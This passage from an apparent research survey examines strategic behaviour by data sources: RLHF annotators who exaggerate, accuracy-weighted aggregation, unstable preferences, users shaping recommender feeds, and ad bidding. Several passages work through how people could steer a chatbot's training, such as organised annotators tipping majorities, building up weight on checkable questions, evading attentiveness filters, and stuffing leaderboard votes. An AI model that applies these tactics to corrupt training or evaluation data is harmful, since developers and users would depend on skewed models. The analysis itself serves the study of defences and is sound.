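Here κ\* depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this second bound also holds if annotators exaggerate, as long as each uses a strategy that is best whatever the others do. They extend both bounds to tasks in which annotators compare whole sequences of actions.

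The first term of the second bound comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of annotators unless each one labels more comparisons. Going from 10 annotators to 40 halves the first term, ignoring logarithms, but each annotator would have to label 64 times as many comparisons to halve the second term too. The second term also has a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If rewards can lie between −5 and 5, this constant includes a factor of about 150.

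More annotators don't always bring the method closer to the best policy. The proof treats the median and the average as nearly equal in a large group, but this fails when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of people give length a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, so long answers give the higher total reward, but the median is −1, so the method chooses short answers no matter how many annotators and comparisons it has. It can find the best policy in the long run only if the median and the average have the same sign for every feature that matters.

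### Trusting annotators who turn out to be right

A developer can also use past accuracy to decide how much each annotator's opinion should count. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, develop a method of this kind that they first proposed in 2024. One of their examples is a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested. Each driver gives a probability, and the app trains its language model on a weighted average of these. Road sensors later show what happened, and the app multiplies each driver's weight by

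$$1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 for congestion and 0 otherwise. With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.

This works like the Brier rule in the section on payments, except that drivers earn influence instead of money. A driver who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of congestion does best by saying 70 per cent.

The driver's best report depends on the exact formula for updating weights. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, multiplies each weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η sets how fast it learns. If η is 1, the same driver's best report is about 81 per cent, because the exponential penalizes large errors less severely. If η is 0.1, her best report is about 71 per cent, so she has little reason to exaggerate when the algorithm learns slowly.

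Hao and Duan compare their method with the most accurate single worker in hindsight. With N workers and T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, this is about 420, or 0.042 per round. With two common alternatives, regret can grow in proportion to T. Inferring the truth from the workers' own answers rewards those who side with the majority, and taking the median never gives full weight to the most accurate worker. If the sensors are wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report differs from her true belief by at most ε, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε. A version that asks only one worker per round also keeps regret proportional to √T.

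In simulations with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the method could ask only one worker per round, it chose the most accurate one nearly 80 per cent of the time after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also used the method to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy. Over 20 rounds with 20,000 training examples each, the method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any alternative they tested. The workers' beliefs came from recorded radio measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the rule.

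The method depends on finding out the right answer later, which is impossible for many of the judgements that RLHF relies on, such as whether a response is tactful or politically fair. It also assumes that workers care about their own total weight. Someone who wants to steer the chatbot could answer the checkable questions honestly, build up weight, and then use it on questions that nobody can check. Even a worker who only wants influence might not behave as the theorem predicts, because her influence depends on her share of everyone's weight, and the theorem doesn't cover shares.

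### Would annotators try to steer the model?

An ordinary annotator can gain very little. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a dataset in which 2,387 people judged chatbot answers. If each person supplied the same number of labels for a particular kind of comparison, one person could change how often the chatbot gives each answer by at most 0.04 percentage points. A tenth of them acting together could change it by up to 10 points, so organised groups are a more plausible threat than individuals.

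Some forms of manipulation need little knowledge. An annotator who always chooses the answer they prefer gains influence under pooled training, even if they have never heard of a reward model. To manipulate the model by pretending to dislike friendliness or love bullet points, an annotator must know how the developer combines the labels and roughly what other people want. Few annotators are likely to know either.

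Paid annotators may also care much more about their pay than about the chatbot. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk lied in answer to screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned, to get better-paid tasks. Such workers are motivated by money, so the peer-prediction payments described earlier are more relevant to them than a median rule.

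The worst cases may also be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested picking an annotator at random on four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. This method lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because none of the datasets had a small group with strong preferences opposed to a large majority with weak ones. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which direction was better. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. These results are weak evidence about how the method would perform for chatbot answers on a subject where a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

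### Labels with no stable preference behind them

All of these results assume that annotators have preferences to report or conceal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations reflect no stable preference. In two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, they compared the ratings that the same person gave to very similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 pairs from PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36 per cent of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were.

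Some of these differences were reasonable, since four of the seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts differed in meaning. But even for the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In PRISM, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

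Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave clearly different ratings to identical answers to the same prompt. They judged that 57 per cent reflected no real attitude and 32 per cent reflected preferences made up on the spot. These percentages cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common such responses are overall.

Inconsistent annotators can change the result even if nobody is trying to influence it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 is very consistent, which may explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether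 such filtering improves reward models.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people often fail to notice when someone changes their choices. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91 per cent of these cases, and some justified the answer they had rejected. This is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than the repeated ratings, because participants saw only one answer while explaining their choice and may have forgotten the other.

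Wu also randomly swapped labels in the data used to train two reward models. The average difference between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped for the smaller model, and about 33 per cent for the larger. But the usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks a pair correctly, fell by less than one percentage point with 10 per cent of labels swapped. Errors did far more damage in close comparisons, where people's preferences are probably also least stable.

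Random labels also make deliberate steering easier. Suppose there are 100 annotators, and the honest ones choose detailed answers 30 per cent of the time. Detailed answers would get a majority of the labels if 29 of the 100 always chose them. If half of the honest annotators chose at random, 17 would be enough. A developer could look for the random ones by repeating questions and removing anyone whose answers change, but the people trying to steer the chatbot would pass that test because they always give the same answer.

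## What users of deployed systems do to the data they leave

Most of the theorems in earlier sections assume that a source knows how the learner will use its data and responds in whatever way benefits it most. Paid annotators may have neither the knowledge nor the motive. People who use a music or video app every day have more reason to care, because the data they leave affect what the app shows them next.

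*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically, because they have little ability to predict how a recommendation algorithm will respond. Later evidence suggests that many users do adapt to the algorithm, usually in simple ways.

### Listeners who teach a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analysed the 657 who had no technical problems, passed the attention checks and didn't behave in extreme ways. The player chose songs at random throughout, so only the instructions differed between groups. The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before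 the second session, they also told a third of participants that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time.

People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent about a fifth less time on each song. Those who had heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered.

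This kind of comparison can separate strategy from noise. Someone who presses buttons carelessly will do so however the data is used, so random assignment makes the noise about equal in both groups. A difference between the groups must then come from what people believe about how the learner will use their data.

But the difference may have an honest cause, which is that people who expect recommendations take more trouble to say what they like. That would help the learner. The experiment counted likes without checking whether people enjoyed the songs. To find out, a researcher could ask the same people to rate the songs again after promising not to use the new ratings for recommendations.

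The effect of the information about likes is also hard to interpret. If people pressed "like" only to get better recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, so some participants may have been following habits from other apps or doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers reply that promising recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as "pause". The promise also raised the number of likes and dislikes by 4.7 among people who often used music services, who had more to gain from good recommendations, and by 1.5 among the others.

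Some participants described sending false signals. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, browsed privately or kept several accounts. About 47 per cent described clearly strategic behaviour on the apps they normally used, and 28 per cent described none. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its estimate of the share of strategic users had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten runs.

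A chatbot company could run a similar test by truthfully telling a random half of its users that their ratings will train the model and the other half that theirs won't. Users with no stable preferences would be equally inconsistent in both groups, while users trying to steer the model would favour their own interests more in the group whose ratings are used for training.

### When shaping a feed misleads the app

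Users can mislead an app even if its objective is exactly the same as theirs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) studies an app that tries out different content on new users and then recommends what they seem to like. The app treats their behaviour as a true reflection of their preferences, but the users know its rule and plan ahead.

The following example is based on theirs, with different numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of a music app's users like rock and pop, and the other 40 per cent like folk and pop. Rock fans enjoy every rock song, folk fans enjoy nine in ten folk songs, and both groups enjoy nine in ten pop songs. During a trial period, each user comes across a random number of songs of each kind, averaging one. The app then recommends five songs of one kind. Each song a user enjoys is worth 1 point.

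Suppose the app assumes that anyone who plays pop but no folk is a rock fan. A folk fan who plays everything she likes will, by chance, play pop but no folk 24 per cent of the time. The app then gives her five rock songs instead of five folk songs, and she would have enjoyed 4.5 of the folk songs on average. This risk lowers her expected score by 1.09 points, while the pop songs in the trial add only 0.9, so she avoids pop. Only rock fans now play pop, which makes the app's assumption correct. The app recommends folk to people who play nothing, because most of them are folk fans.

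Both groups would be better off if the app recommended pop to everyone. The average folk fan's total would rise from 5.4 to 6.3 points, and the average rock fan's from about 6.2 to 6.4. But the app cannot discover this, because its data suggest that folk fans never listen to pop. If folk fans had been honest from the start, the app would have recommended pop whenever it was unsure, and they would have had no reason to avoid pop.

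In the original example, the minority also plays songs of its own kind that it dislikes. Doing so gains it nothing, because anyone who avoids all other music already gets the right recommendations. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that honesty isn't an equilibrium if users care enough about later recommendations, the app recommends at least two kinds of content, no user is indifferent between them, and no user likes everything or nothing of any kind. The honest outcome above is possible only because the example doesn't meet these last conditions.

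One remedy is for the app to promise to ignore what people do with popular content, so that folk fans can play pop without affecting their recommendations. This commitment means the app loses some useful information. The app could also give minorities extra weight, or choose trial songs that are both popular and informative.

Haupt and colleagues also surveyed 100 American TikTok users. Nearly 60 per cent said they did things to influence their feed, and around 30 per cent said they would watch different videos in a private mode.

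Shaping a feed can also help both the user and the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos she enjoys because the clicks would mislead the platform about her taste. This raises both her payoff and the platform's.

People may also send false signals to help others. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Most of the 20 who had interacted for this reason wanted to promote sources they liked or supported morally.

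The theory in the same paper explains how this can work. Many recommendation systems find patterns in a table of users and items and discard the weaker ones. If m users all give the same rating r to n items, the strength of that pattern, called its singular value, is r√(mn). Suppose 90 readers each give ten popular books a rating of 1, and ten other readers do the same for four niche books. The patterns have strengths of 30 and 6.3. If the system detects only patterns stronger than 6.5, it misses the second one and recommends popular books to the ten readers as well. If 40 of the 90 also falsely give one of the niche books a rating of 1, the second pattern's strength rises to 6.9. The recommendations then become more accurate, because the ten readers get niche books and the 90 still get popular ones.

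Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. They simulated a campaign in which 80 per cent of readers with mainstream tastes supported ten niche books. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved and overall accuracy barely changed, but few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of readers.

Data can also mislead a system when nobody is trying to influence it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommendation system learned from the behaviour the campaign had changed, so the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

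### Store managers and advertisers

Zara's store managers are a standard example of people who distort labels, but the evidence about them is limited. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes work with the company on its weekly shipments. Managers, whose rewards depended mainly on sales, saw which items the warehouse had but not how many. Warehouse staff usually reduced their requests to fit the stock. Caro and Gallien "believe" managers frequently asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected a shortage, but don't present this as a measurement.

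Managers have a clear incentive to inflate their requests. If a manager needs 20 coats and expects the warehouse to send half of what she requests, she should ask for 40. If every manager does this, the warehouse has to cut requests further, and the managers need to ask for even more.

Zara's new system forecasts demand from managers' input and from past sales, which are harder to fake than requests. A computer model then sets the shipments. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new process increased sales by 3 to 4 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from relying less on inflated requests, but the model also took over the work of dividing hundreds of items in several sizes among more than a thousand stores, which was probably too much for the warehouse staff.

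Search advertising provides better evidence. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, analysed a year of bids, starting in June 2002, in 1,000 markets run by Overture, which later became part of Yahoo. Each market sold advertising space beside the results for one search phrase, and advertisers generally paid the amount they bid for each click.

Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the lowest permitted bid is 5 cents. They outbid each other one cent at a time until the second bids 61 cents. The first can't profitably outbid that, so he drops to 5 cents, the second drops to 6, and the cycle starts again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most phrases, often because both advertisers used software that followed this rule. If each price lasts equally long, the top price averages about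 33 cents. In a second-price auction with one advertising space and honest bids, it would be 60 cents.

The effect on Overture's total revenue is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as their true value for a click, then calculated what Overture would have earned if advertisers had bid honestly under VCG payments. Revenue would have been about 7 per cent higher on average for phrases with at least ten bidders, but 34 per cent lower across all phrases. These estimates may be too low, because advertisers may have valued clicks at more than they ever bid.

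By 2005, Yahoo and Google had both adopted rules closer to a second-price auction. For ten search phrases, advertisements still stayed in first place for a median of only 14 minutes on each site. During one three-hour period on Yahoo, two websites swapped first place 14 times. Strategic bidding is a likely explanation, though advertisers may also have dropped out when they reached a spending limit.

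### How much calculation the theorems need

A source may not need to calculate its best response to do serious damage. The advertiser whose best plan was to refuse 46 times, for a gain of $756, would still have gained $665 by refusing 20 times, and at least that much with any number of refusals from 20 to 100. With 20 refusals, the seller would have received only $119.

Other results require much more of the source, as the table shows.

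| Result | What the source does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A seller who cuts prices quickly loses to a patient buyer | Refuses at first | That refusals lower the price |
| Least squares rewards false labels | Exaggerates | Whether its prediction is too high or too low |
| Pooled training of a chatbot rewards exaggeration | Always chooses its favourite answer | Only its own preference |
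| Cheap talk can't be fully honest | Exaggerates slightly | Which way the learner's preferences differ |
| Almost every voting rule with three or more possible winners gives someone a reason to lie | Reports a particular false ranking | How other people will vote |
| An uninformed player can't always get its Stackelberg value | Imitates another type for the whole game | How the learner would respond to that type |
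| Some players can't learn to predict each other | Optimises exactly or almost exactly | Its own payoffs and the probability of each move by the other player |

The results near the top of the table are the most worrying for everyday systems. The laboratory study of regression suggests that people notice such incentives. Knowing more details can still help, as it did when participants in the Kenya experiment could see the formula.

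For the results near the bottom, a source that can't calculate its best strategy may leave the learner better off than the theorem suggests. It may also make mistakes that no equilibrium would predict. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes that people act on "folk theories" of how an algorithm works, which can differ from how it really responds. A learner that assumes sources follow the ideal strategy could then correct for distortions that aren't there.

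### Ratings from chatbot users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted to find out, but they have no incentive to read both answers carefully. OpenAI also can't easily mix in questions with known answers, because users write the questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and counting how often each user prefers the stronger one. If careful people choose it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

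$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Attentiveness runs from 0 for a user who clicks at random to 1 for one who is always careful. If μ is 70 per cent, a user who chooses the stronger model 60 per cent of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness from the distribution across all users and updating that distribution. The company trains its model only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a cutoff.

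The labels alone can't determine both attentiveness and μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60 per cent, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ at 100 per cent. Cai and Li suggest that experts estimate μ from a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the estimate could easily be 67 per cent when the true figure is 60, and fully attentive users would then appear to have an attentiveness of only about 0.6.

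Cai and Li prove that if μ is known and the same for everyone, the method recovers the true spread of attentiveness as the number of users and the number of labels from each user grow. They also report that the method captured users' behaviour and that filtering the labels improved the trained models. But the method may need many labels from each person. Telling a careful user from a random one with a 5 per cent error rate takes about 70 labels if μ is 70 per cent and about 270 if μ is 60 per cent.

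The method assumes that users range from careless to careful and that none of them want to steer the model. Suppose μ is 70 per cent and a user answers honestly except in the one in 20 comparisons that concern her employer, where she always chooses the more flattering answer. That answer is equally likely to come from either model, so she chooses the stronger model 69 per cent of the time overall. Her attentiveness therefore appears to be 0.95, and the company keeps her labels. If the company discards half of all labels as careless, her share of the remaining labels doubles.

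The method can also exclude honest people with unusual tastes. Someone who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's plainer style may choose each model half the time, just like someone who clicks at random. To detect steering, the company would have to look at what users choose on particular subjects, as well as how often they prefer the stronger model.

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers are vulnerable to manipulation when the scores are close. Suppose the score is the share of votes won, and two chatbots with 10,000 votes each have scored 50 and 50.5 per cent. About 100 extra votes for the lower one would bring it level, and ten people could cast those with ten votes each. Hiding the chatbots' names until after the vote makes this harder, but only if voters can't recognise a chatbot from its answers.
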